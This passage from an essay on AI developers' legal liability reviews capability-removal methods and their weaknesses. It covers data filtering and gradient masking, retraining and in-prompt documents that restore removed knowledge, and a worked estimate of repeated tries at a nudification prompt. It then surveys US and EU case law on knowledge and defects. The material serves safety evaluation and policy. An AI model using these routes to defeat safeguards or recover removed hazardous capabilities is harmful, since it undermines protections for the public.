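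The filtered models scored far below an unfiltered one on hazardous biology, and no better than guessing on one version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. Before retraining, filtering appeared no better than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful examples. But the filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, whereas attackers could usually undo earlier methods within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models remained as ignorant as before.

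Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier results, but a determined attacker could easily run that many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They suspect that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, though they did not test this.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up what it had never learned. The researchers expect such a model to offer limited extra help, because a person could use the search tool directly. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no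 defence the researchers tried withstood supplied text combined with retraining.

A filter also discards harmless documents and misses some hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

### Collecting the capability in a removable part

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is partly a response to those mistakes. During training, an algorithm calculates a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of its next adjustment. Gradient routing controls which weights the hazardous examples can adjust, so that hazardous knowledge collects in a reserved part of the model. The developer deletes that part after training.

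The 2024 version blocked gradients partway through the calculation, which disturbed the adjustments to other weights and let some hazardous information leak into them. Shilov and colleagues tested a variant called selective gradient masking. When the training text is hazardous, the algorithm calculates every gradient normally and then sets those outside the reserved part to zero. When the text is clearly harmless, it switches the reserved part off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text of uncertain status trains the whole model.

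Shilov and colleagues tried this on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the stand-in for a hazard. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block of layers for biology. After they set the reserved weights to zero, the model predicted biology text worse than did models trained on filtered data with the same performance on general subjects. The method took 5% to 6% more computing power. They then retrained each model until it matched the biology performance of one trained on all the data.

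| Method | Retraining steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter that removed biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Restoring the knowledge therefore took about two-thirds of that amount after gradient masking, which is close to training the model on biology again, and less than a tenth after RMU.

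The method also tolerates missed labels. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The method does better because once labelled examples have made the reserved part of the model specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly adjusts that part too.

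Roland and colleagues extended the idea in July 2026 with a method called GRAM, which adds a separate module for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A company could turn the virology module on for a vetted laboratory and off for the public without training two models.

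The results are given as compute ratios. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. With half of the training text unlabelled, GRAM reduced the ratio to 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to remove, while filtering reduced it only to 0.85. The ratio stays fairly high partly because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary English. With all of the text labelled, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

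The evidence is still thin for a commercial developer. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, which they describe as representing a limited adversary. Both papers measured how well models predicted text, and neither showed that a model had lost the ability to help with a real weapon.

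### What would count as proof of removal

A developer who claims to have removed a capability is claiming that the model no longer has it, and needs evidence that rules the capability out. The developer should first repeat, on the treated model, whatever elicitation originally revealed the capability. If that no longer reveals it, the developer can base further tests on the experiments above.

Retraining is the most informative test. The developer retrains the treated model on part of the forbidden subject and tests it on facts from another part, as Deeb and Roger did. It then does the same with a model that never had the knowledge. If the two improve at the same rate, there was probably little left to recover. Large commercial models usually have no such counterpart, so the developer may have to use a smaller model trained on filtered data for comparison. The developer should report how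 much retraining it tried, since "resists retraining" means little without a number. It should also try harmless retraining of the kind that undid circuit breaking.

The developer should next test the model in other formats and languages. Deeb and Roger used plain text to make models unlearn facts, then tested them with multiple-choice questions, because an unlearning method may suppress an answer in one format but not in another. Similarly, a model that has unlearned something in English may still answer when asked in Portuguese. The developer should also test the model with relevant documents in the prompt, especially if the deployed system can search the web.

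Developers need to check the test questions, because a model could seem to remember biology when it has only learned to spot patterns in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, nearly twice the score expected from guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

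Finally, the developer has to measure the damage to neighbouring abilities, which a general score will barely show. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. If a model's scores in high-school and college biology both fell from 60% to 25%, its average across all subjects would drop by only about 1.2 percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly reported those two subjects separately. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the stricter filter disproportionately harmed the model's abilities in medicine, chemistry and environmental science, a loss that a hospital or a water company would notice at once.

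A treated model that fails the retraining test may still be safer to offer than before. The developer can say the capability is now harder to reach, but should not tell a regulator or a customer that it is gone.

### Capabilities made of lawful parts

Every method here depends on a boundary between what the model should lose and what it should keep. Many prohibited capabilities have no such boundary, although detailed knowledge of how to modify a particular virus has a reasonably clear one because it comes from a limited set of documents.

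A program that searches a disk, encrypts the files and sends a key to a remote server could be a backup tool or ransomware, depending on who holds the key and whether the owner agreed. A model that can write the backup tool already has nearly everything it needs to write ransomware. Removing the model's ability to encrypt files would also take that ability away from honest programmers, while removing only examples of ransomware from the training data would probably leave the model able to assemble the parts on request. The same difficulty arises with an image generator that has learned to depict children and adult nudity from separate, lawful pictures.

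A cyberweapon needs several components, such as a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and some of these have legitimate uses. Li and colleagues wrote their cybersecurity questions about components that are mainly offensive, which makes for a better test but leaves knowledge of the shared components in the model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a forbidden capability overlaps substantially with a desirable one, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly by any method.

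Behavioural tendencies also seem hard to remove. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made models less resistant to certain attacks. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, but fails for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge. This explanation is speculative but fits the results so far.

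When a prohibited capability comes from combining several components, better tools for inspecting weights may not help. The developer might locate every component precisely and find that each one also serves lawful users. The output is unlawful because of how the request combines the components, so the developer has to control requests and outputs or limit the whole model.

### Whether failing to prepare is a fault

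Filtering and gradient masking are the most convincing methods, but developers can't apply either one to a model already in use. The company with 10 million requests a day would have to train a new model from scratch to use them, and that would not change how the current model handles today's requests.

Whether the company was at fault for not using these methods earlier depends on what it knew when training began. The case against it is strongest if it didn't filter its training data. O'Brien and colleagues showed in August 2025 that a simple filter adds less than 1% to the computation used in training, and Shilov and colleagues wrote later that year that leading developers were increasingly filtering their data. A company that then trained on everything it could collect, including material its own policy identified as hazardous, would need to explain why.

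A developer that did not filter its training data might have a good explanation. The 1% figure covers only running the filter, not the expert labelling or the value of the harmless science that the filter discards. The published tests cover models only up to 6.9 billion weights. The hazard may be a combination that no filter would have prevented, or one that nobody foresaw. A developer that considered filtering and recorded reasons like these for rejecting it is in a much better position than one that never considered it.

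The omission is harder to excuse for an open-weight model, since the developer cannot recall released copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on measures before release, because monitoring afterwards is difficult. These developers may not fully control any stage after the choice of training data.

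The evidence for gradient masking comes from small models and stand-in subjects, and adopting it would mean redesigning the training of a very expensive product. It would be unreasonable to blame a developer for not having used it by the end of 2026, though that could change if someone shows that it works on a large commercial model.

Once a company has demonstrated a prohibited capability in one model, it can no longer call the same hazard unforeseeable when it trains the next. It should therefore decide before that training starts whether to filter the data, and it should record its reasons. It also needs to decide separately what to do about the deployed model. Even if it filtered that model's training data carefully, it has to protect the public just as urgently as a company that never tried, because its past care does not change the danger the model poses.

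## When such evidence counts as knowledge in law

Whether a company legally knows about a prohibited capability depends on what exactly it knew and how certain it was. Demonstrating the capability in its own laboratory gives the company knowledge in the ordinary sense, but that may not be enough in law. The company with 10 million requests a day is certain that its model has the capability. It may not know whether anyone obtained a forbidden answer yesterday, and under many legal rules only knowledge of such an event counts.

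Perez notes that US law has not determined what evidence should trigger the shutdown of a running AI system, or whose knowledge should count in that decision. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about video recorders, counterfeit jewellery, pacemakers and truck wheels, which do not all support the same answer.

### How firmly the company knew

Actual knowledge is what a person or company in fact knew. Constructive knowledge is what a court treats a company as knowing because it should have found out. In a typical example, the US Consumer Product Safety Act penalises companies that "knowingly" break certain duties, and defines the word to include what a reasonable person would have learned by taking due care.

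Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat someone who strongly suspects a fact and takes care not to confirm it as though they knew it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a Hong Kong company had copied a French firm's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents without telling him that the fryer was a copy. The US Supreme Court found the company wilfully blind. It held that a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Ignoring a known risk is only recklessness, and failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed is negligence.

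In The Star Sea (2001), a dispute over a ship's insurance, the House of Lords held that "blind-eye" knowledge in English law requires a firmly grounded suspicion about specific facts. A vague sense that something may be wrong with the fleet is not enough.

The table applies each grade to the hypothetical company, with some further facts invented for the purpose.

| Grade | What a court looks for | How the company could come to have it |
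|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Test records, messages and minutes that show what its staff knew | Its researchers confirm that the model has the capability. |
| Wilful blindness | A belief that a fact is highly probable, and a deliberate step to avoid confirming it | Engineers are nearly sure that one customer is extracting prohibited material, and a manager has them delete that customer's logs unread. |
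| Constructive knowledge | What a reasonable company in the same position would have discovered | The company never searches its logs for the prompts that worked in the laboratory. A search would have turned up 40 successful uses. |

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a strong suspicion, and a company that has never tested its model may have no such suspicion. Once it has the laboratory result, it can no longer claim it had no reason to suspect misuse. Even then, a manager's decision to cancel a planned search of the logs is much stronger evidence of wilful blindness than a manager's never having thought of searching them.

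### General and specific knowledge in US cases

Several US cases concern suppliers who knew that some customers were breaking the law but did not know which. The earliest modern case is Sony v. Universal (1984), in which film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people could use it to copy television programmes unlawfully. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony. The recorder had substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later, and the Court found no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller liable merely because it should have known that some buyers would infringe.

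In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), eBay's general knowledge was much stronger. The jeweller Tiffany had made two rounds of test purchases of supposed Tiffany silver on eBay and judged about three-quarters of it counterfeit. The trial judge criticised the method but accepted that a significant portion of the listings were for fakes. eBay removed the listings Tiffany reported. A federal appeals court held that this was enough under trademark law, because eBay would be liable only if it continued to serve sellers when it knew, or had reason to know, that particular listings were infringing. The court added that a company with reason to suspect particular sellers must not deliberately avoid finding out whether they are infringing.

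The same appeals court reached a similar result in Viacom v. YouTube (2012). The dispute concerned a "safe harbour", a statutory protection for websites that host other people's material. YouTube employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of the site's streams contained copyrighted material. The court held that such estimates alone did not remove the protection. It said a site loses the protection only if it knows of specific infringing items, or of facts that would make them obvious to a reasonable person, and fails to remove them. The court sent the case back to the lower court partly because some internal emails discussed particular clips.

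If the hypothetical company were in eBay's position, its laboratory finding would be like Tiffany's test purchases. The finding would show that the forbidden thing could be obtained, and perhaps how often, but wouldn't identify any specific transaction.

Courts have applied similar reasoning in cases about violence. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), victims of a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had aided ISIS by failing to remove enough of its accounts and posts. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the companies had given ISIS no special treatment and had not consciously taken part in the attack. In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), the Court accepted that gun manufacturers knew some dealers sold unlawfully to Mexican drug cartels. Mexico still lost, partly because it did not identify a specific unlawful sale that the manufacturers had intended to assist.

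The strictest of these decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to share music unlawfully. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, although it claimed that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement reported to it. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

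On 25 March 2026, the Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Knowing that customers infringe and doing too little about it does not meet either test.

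Cox knew which connections people had repeatedly used to infringe, but the majority held that even such specific knowledge was not enough to make it liable. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority seemingly rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years. It is uncertain whether courts will extend the ruling beyond copyright, for example to the trademark rules in Tiffany.

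Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She objected that it would let a provider sell a connection to a company it knows hosts only pirated material. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a further ground of liability, but she found that Cox lacked the necessary intent. Cox could tell from a notice which connection someone had used, but that person might be anyone in the household or a neighbour with the password.

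### Does the same reasoning protect a developer?

These rules protect suppliers partly for the sake of their lawful customers. If general knowledge of misuse were enough for liability, Sony could have safely avoided it only by no longer selling video recorders, and every buyer who recorded programmes lawfully would have lost out. A general-purpose model also has a vast number of lawful uses, so this reason applies fully to it.

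Another reason is that a supplier often cannot tell lawful customers from unlawful ones. The U.S. Supreme Court emphasised in Cox that an internet provider has limited knowledge of how people use its service and cannot directly control that use. In Smith & Wesson, Mexico failed to show that the manufacturers could find out which dealers were supplying the cartels. By contrast, a developer that hosts its own model handles every request and answer on its servers, where it can run a classifier, keep a record and close an account. This difference could be decisive under Sotomayor's reasoning, which relied on what Cox could not know. It would matter much less under the majority's rule, because failing to prevent infringement is not enough for liability, even if prevention is easy.

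The developer of an open-weight model is closer to Sony, since it cannot see what people do with copies on their own computers. But it chose to release copies it could not control, and a court might hold that choice against it.

More fundamentally, all these cases concern secondary liability, liability for a wrong someone else commits. Cox carried music that its subscribers chose to copy, and Smith & Wesson made guns that other people fired. A model that writes ransomware produces the prohibited code itself, on the developer's equipment. If the law treats the developer as the one who produced it, the developer has committed the wrong directly and cannot rely on Cox.

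Developers can reply that the user made the output and they only supplied the tool. Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008) gives this argument some support. In that case, an appeals court held that a cable company's customers, not the company, made the copies when they used its remote recording service. The analogy is imperfect because those customers selected existing programmes, whereas a model composes most of its answer. A user who types one sentence and receives 300 lines of working malware has contributed very little of the harmful part. The developer's argument is much stronger if the user supplies the harmful text and asks the model only to correct the spelling.

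*The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, lists generative AI services among those that the Cox decision may affect. The decision probably helps a developer defend against a claim that it assisted its users' copyright infringement. The developer would lose that protection if it advertised the forbidden use or built a special version of the model with no substantial lawful purpose.

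In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose changing the law in the opposite direction. They point to nuclear power, where an operator can be liable for harm that a third party causes if the operator's security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for misuse of their systems. A rule designed for radioactive material would be excessive for most of what a language model can do, but it makes more sense for the few capabilities that could lead to mass casualties.

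### The European rule for hosting services

EU law exempts a hosting service from liability for its users' material unless the service knows of illegal activity or of facts that make it apparent. In the joined cases YouTube and Cyando (2021), a music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users uploaded without permission, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-hosting company Cyando over medical books. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the knowledge must be of specific illegal acts, so a service does not lose the exemption merely because it knows that some uploads must be unlawful.

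However, the court also had to decide whether the platforms were communicating the works to the public, which would make them directly responsible. It held that a platform may be directly responsible if it knows, or ought to know, in general terms that users are sharing protected works unlawfully, and fails to introduce the technical measures that a reasonably diligent operator would use. A platform with only general knowledge may therefore have to take general precautions, even though it has no particular upload to remove.

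This is a sensible model for a developer with aggregate knowledge. The company with 10 million requests a day cannot block specific requests it has not identified, but it can install a classifier, search its logs and limit how often an account may repeat a refused request. The court's ruling concerned copyright and video platforms, so it applies here only by analogy.

The exemption, now in the EU's Digital Services Act, probably does not cover a model's answers. It applies to information that a user provides, and a model's user usually provides only the question. The exemption could protect a separate website where users post images they made with the model, until its operator learns of a particular unlawful image.

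### When knowledge of the whole group is enough

Product safety law often does not require specific knowledge. In Boston Scientific (2015), two German health insurers sought compensation for the cost of replacing pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The manufacturer had found that devices in the same product groups were prone to fail, but nobody had detected a fault in the devices that surgeons removed. According to *Defective Products* (West, 2015), the Court of Justice had to decide whether a device could be defective without proof of a fault in that device, and whether the cost of replacing it was recoverable.

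The court decided the first question in the patients' favour. It held that where products in the same group or series have a potential defect, such a product "may be classified as defective" without proof that it has the defect itself (quoted in In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*). The judges reasoned that the producer and the injured person should share technological risk fairly, and that the patients were particularly vulnerable and entitled to expect a high level of safety.

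Proof that a whole group of devices is defective doesn't always mean that every device has to be removed. The court held that the producer had to pay for replacement if that was necessary to restore the level of safety that patients could expect. It was necessary for the pacemakers. The defibrillators had a faulty magnetic switch, and the German courts had to decide whether doctors could solve the problem by turning the switch off.

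Only some of the pacemakers may have been faulty, whereas every user of a hosted model reaches the same weights. The AI developer's uncertainty is about which requests will draw out the capability. The case for calling the model defective as a whole is stronger in that no user receives a sound copy, but weaker in that most users will never make a request that draws out the capability, while a pacemaker patient can do nothing to avoid the risk.

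The ruling may also apply only to very dangerous products. Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, quotes a passage that connects the potential lack of safety to the "abnormal potential for damage" of such devices. That description would fit a model that gives effective help with a biological weapon, but it applies much less well to one that sometimes reproduces a song lyric.

Boston Scientific is a ruling about defects, and the claim did not require proof of what the producer knew. Bergkamp (2017) explains in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* that the directive the court applied imposes liability without fault. The directive's successor, which expressly covers software, does the same. The ruling is relevant to aggregate knowledge because evidence about a group can be enough to establish a defect, so a producer that has such evidence cannot insist on proof for each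 item.

An older US case, United States v. General Motors (1975), goes further in one respect, because the government could rely on the record of failures alone and did not have to identify an engineering mistake or otherwise explain why the product failed. The government wanted the company to notify owners of pickup trucks whose wheels had a record of breaking. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a part is defective under the vehicle safety law if it has a significant number of failures in normal use. The number need only be more than trivial, and a court should judge it by the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety.

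If a court applied this approach to AI, a developer could not avoid a finding of defect by saying it could not locate the capability. The regulator would have to show that the model produced prohibited answers in normal use more often than acceptable, but would not need to identify the weights responsible. A single demonstration on a laboratory copy without safeguards would probably not be enough, because nobody uses the model in that form.

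General Motors also blamed the truck owners, many of whom had overloaded their vehicles. The court treated ordinary overloading as normal use because a manufacturer should foresee it. An AI developer can also foresee ordinary attempts to get around its safeguards, such as rephrasing a request, but perhaps not an attack that takes a specialist months to devise.

It is hard to say what counts as significant for a model. One prohibited answer in 10 million requests is a very low rate, but it comes to one a day for the hypothetical company. A court that asked how important the part was to safety would presumably tolerate a daily rude joke but not daily instructions for making nerve gas.

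The Consumer Product Safety Act sets a lower threshold still. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must report to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission when it obtains information that "reasonably supports" the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company doesn't have to be certain, and nobody needs to have been hurt. The Commission's regulations require a report within 24 hours of obtaining the information. If it is unclear whether the company must report, it may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than 10 working days.

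A model running on a company's own servers is probably not a consumer product under this Act, so the duty may not apply directly, though a model inside a toy is more likely to qualify. Even so, the rule shows that a legislature can impose a duty based on incomplete evidence, provided the duty is modest. Telling a regulator about a possible hazard costs a company far less than paying $1 billion in damages, so it makes sense to require less proof.

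This also explains much of why the cases seem to conflict. Courts require specific knowledge, and sometimes intent, before they hold a supplier liable for someone else's wrong. They accept evidence about a group when deciding whether the supplier's own product is safe enough, or whether the supplier should warn people or fix it. A developer with aggregate knowledge therefore has a good defence against a claim that it aided a particular crime, but would struggle to argue that it had no reason to act.

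### Near-certainty that someone will be hurt

Suppose the company learns that its deployed model, with all safeguards on, gives a prohibited answer once in every 10 million requests. It can expect about 30 such answers in a month. If the requests are independent, the chance of none is

$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{300{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-30} \approx 10^{-13}.$$

The company is as certain as anyone can be about the future that its model will give somebody a prohibited answer. Many of those answers may cause no injury, but suppose the capability is dangerous enough that some certainly will.

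In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, courts can treat people as intending a result if they are substantially certain that their act will cause it. In her opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's Cox decision, Sotomayor gives the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person. Courts rarely apply this reasoning to large enterprises, though it would seem to imply that a company intends the harm it foresees. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, would limit the rule to cases where the harm is nearly certain to fall on a particular person or on someone in a small group in one place.

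The law professor Kenneth Simons defends a distinction of this kind in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A firm that builds a skyscraper may know from experience that a worker will probably die. It has statistical knowledge, meaning near-certainty that its activity will hurt somebody. A driver who sees a man lying in the road and drives on has individualised knowledge, which Simons considers much harder to excuse. (This is separate from the puzzle that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss, which is whether statistics alone can prove who caused a harm that has already happened.)

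The argument depends on the fact that statistical knowledge arises from repeating an act that carries only a small risk each time. A surgeon who performs one justified operation with a 0.1% risk of death does nothing wrong. A hospital that performs 10,000 such operations can expect ten deaths, but it would be strange to say that it knowingly kills people when every operation was justified. Performing more operations makes a death more certain without making the risk to any patient less acceptable.

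Treating statistical certainty as intent would also penalise companies for being large. A hundred small AI companies might each be fairly confident of causing no harm this month, while one large company serving all their customers would be nearly certain of causing some. The public would face the same danger in both cases, so it would be odd to count only the large company as an intentional wrongdoer.

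This is persuasive only if each small risk is justified. If the hospital's operations were unnecessary, performing 10,000 of them would be far worse than performing one. A developer therefore cannot use the size of its service as an excuse. It still has to show that the benefits of running the model with its existing safeguards justify the risk to the people who may suffer.

The argument also depends on how one counts acts. We could say that the company performs 10 million separate acts a day, each with a tiny risk, or that its managers make a single decision each morning to leave the model running, which is nearly certain to produce a prohibited answer within days. Both descriptions fit the mathematics equally well, but the second seems more accurate when the managers have just read a report on the capability and are meeting to decide what to do about it.

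The identity of the victim cannot be what matters either, because a terrorist who leaves a bomb in a station does not know who will die, yet no court would treat him as merely careless. The better explanation is that he imposes a very high risk on a few people at once. A model's risks may sometimes be concentrated too, in a few requests that succeed unusually often. A company that knows such a request is circulating can no longer describe its risk as many tiny risks added together.

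A rule that counted only identified victims would reward companies for not identifying them. Simons's distinction is a good reason not to call every large developer an intentional wrongdoer, but it doesn't excuse developers from taking care, because negligence doesn't require knowing who the victim will be.

### Whose knowledge is the company's?

A company can know something only through people. Suppose one of its researchers has found a prompt that triggers the capability in the laboratory, a support agent has received three complaints that mention similar wording, and the manager who approves releases has heard about neither the prompt nor the complaints. None of them knows that members of the public are using the capability, though anyone who combined their information would see it at once.

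US courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn within the scope of their jobs, if the information is material to their duties. Some courts have also combined what different employees know. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer had repeatedly avoided triggering a report on large cash withdrawals by presenting several smaller cheques at once. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what all its employees knew. It reasoned that companies should not escape a duty by dividing their work into compartments.

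Other courts are reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining what individually innocent employees knew. In United States v. Science Applications International Corporation (2010), the appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury find on that basis alone that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. Under this approach, the three employees' combined information might oblige the AI company to make a report, but would not show that it deliberately deceived anyone.

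English law traditionally treats a person's fault or knowledge as the company's only if that person is senior enough to represent it. In Tesco v Nattrass (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of one supermarket was too junior. Parliament relaxed this rule for economic crimes in 2023, so that a company can be liable for what its senior managers do within their authority. Courts can also adapt the rule to the purpose of a statute. In Meridian (1995), two investment managers had bought a large stake in a company without telling their board. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, decided that their knowledge was enough to trigger a duty to disclose the purchase. Otherwise, a board could have avoided the duty by ignoring what its managers did.

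German courts expect a business to organise itself so that important information reaches the people who need it, but they too hesitate to find deliberate wrongdoing by combining what different people in the business knew.

US consumer-product regulations treat a company as having information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance. They normally allow at most five days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. An AI developer would do well to adopt a similar limit. It could require its testing team to report any confirmed prohibited capability to a named executive within five days, and give that executive access to user complaints about the same capability. Outside testers would also need a named recipient, because a report may well count as received when it reaches the right person's inbox,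 even if that person hasn't read it.

### The incentive not to test

If liability depends on actual knowledge, a developer may decide that it is safer not to find out what its model can do. A company that spends millions on elicitation, then finds and records a prohibited capability, has created evidence against itself, while a company that never tested an equally dangerous model can truthfully say that it did not know.

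Deliberate ignorance is a danger in other industries too. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the governance of Japan's nuclear industry encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems persisted despite formal compliance with the rules. Even without conspiring to hide anything, people in such a system may learn which studies nobody wants to commission.

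Constructive knowledge is the most obvious remedy because it stops the second company from benefiting from its ignorance. A developer can't easily defend itself by saying that its competitors don't test either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat operator at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs lacked one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. If a standard battery of tests costs much less than the harm it could prevent, a court may reason the same way.

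The injured person still has to show that reasonable testing would have found the capability, and a weak attempt at elicitation can miss it. More importantly, constructive knowledge is not enough where a rule requires something stronger. In Sony v. Universal, the Supreme Court refused to base copyright liability on what a seller should have known, and after Cox even actual knowledge may not be enough. The objection is therefore strong when a developer is accused of assisting someone else's wrong, but much weaker in negligence and product safety law.

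Legislators can also require developers to test, as the EU already does for the most powerful models. A company then gains nothing by remaining ignorant, because failing to test is itself a breach. But a reluctant company might technically comply by running a few hundred obvious prompts without trying to get past the model's safeguards. To be useful, the law has to specify how thoroughly the company must test, or let an outsider run the tests.

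Another answer is to protect those who test in good faith. The Digital Services Act does this for hosting services, which do not lose their exemption from liability solely because they voluntarily search for illegal content in good faith and with care. They must still act on any specific illegal item they find. A US rule of evidence with a similar aim generally bars an injured person from using a company's later safety improvements to prove that the company was at fault. Many courts don't extend this protection to the internal investigation that led to the improvements, so a test report may still be admissible.

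Companies sometimes try to protect themselves by having lawyers commission the tests. In the United States, legal privilege can keep communications with a lawyer confidential, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts. The researchers would still know that the model has a prohibited capability, and a court could require them to say so under oath.

Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces a company's liability overall. They rely partly on research into nuclear security, in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough governance records could help to show due care. The same may well hold for AI, but the evidence comes from another industry, and the benefit depends on what the records contain. Records of a test in March, a classifier in April and a second test in May help the company, while records that stop after the March test give a claimant strong evidence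 against it.

Any legal protection for testing should distinguish between having a test result and failing to act on it. If the mere existence of a result could not count against a company for a short, fixed period, the company could look for prohibited capabilities without immediately worsening its legal position. The protection should end if the company does nothing with what it finds, since an ignored test does not help the people the model later harms.

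## When the law forbids the capability itself

A company's state of mind matters much less under an EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The EU's AI Act defines a system's provider as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A provider can break the ban without knowing of any victim, because the ban depends mainly on what a system can foreseeably produce and how well its provider has guarded against that.

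### The wording of the ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two points to Article 5(1) of the EU AI Act, which lists forbidden practices. Both apply to "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain systems.

Point (ba) covers a system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material". The material must show "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts" or such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban doesn't apply if there is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" from that person.

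Point (bb) covers a system that "generates or manipulates material or performance" as defined in two parts of the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The definitions include realistic images of children who do not exist, and consent is irrelevant. The one exception, "where a 'without right' defence applies under national law", protects people such as police officers who have a lawful reason to handle the material.

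Taken alone, these two points would ban almost every capable image generator, so a new paragraph 1a limits when the ban applies to a provider. A system is banned if producing the material is its "intended purpose". It is also banned if it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" and its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the output, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and "correct observed or reported misuse".

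The regulation's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, add that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate such material. So even under a rule this strict, a provider may keep the capability in the weights but may not offer it to the public without safeguards.

### A general image model under the test

Suppose the company with 10 million requests a day also hosts a general image model that can edit photographs. The model's intended purpose is lawful, and the company can prove this from its instructions and advertising. A button labelled "undress" or an advertisement that hinted at the same use would defeat that argument.

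The company will find it much harder to argue that the output was unforeseeable. Anyone who offers a tool for editing photographs of people can foresee that some users will try to remove the clothes. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the managers thought about it. A provider whose model has learned nothing about nude bodies would have a better argument, though it would need evidence that its training data contained no nudity.

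The regulation does not define "reproducible". A sensible reading is that someone who follows similar steps can expect to get the result again. Say a user reports a prompt that turns a clothed photograph into a nude one, and the company's engineers try it 200 times on a picture of an adult colleague who has agreed to the test. If 12 attempts succeed, the success rate is 6%, and a user who tries 40 times has a

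$$1 - 0.94^{40} \approx 92\%$$

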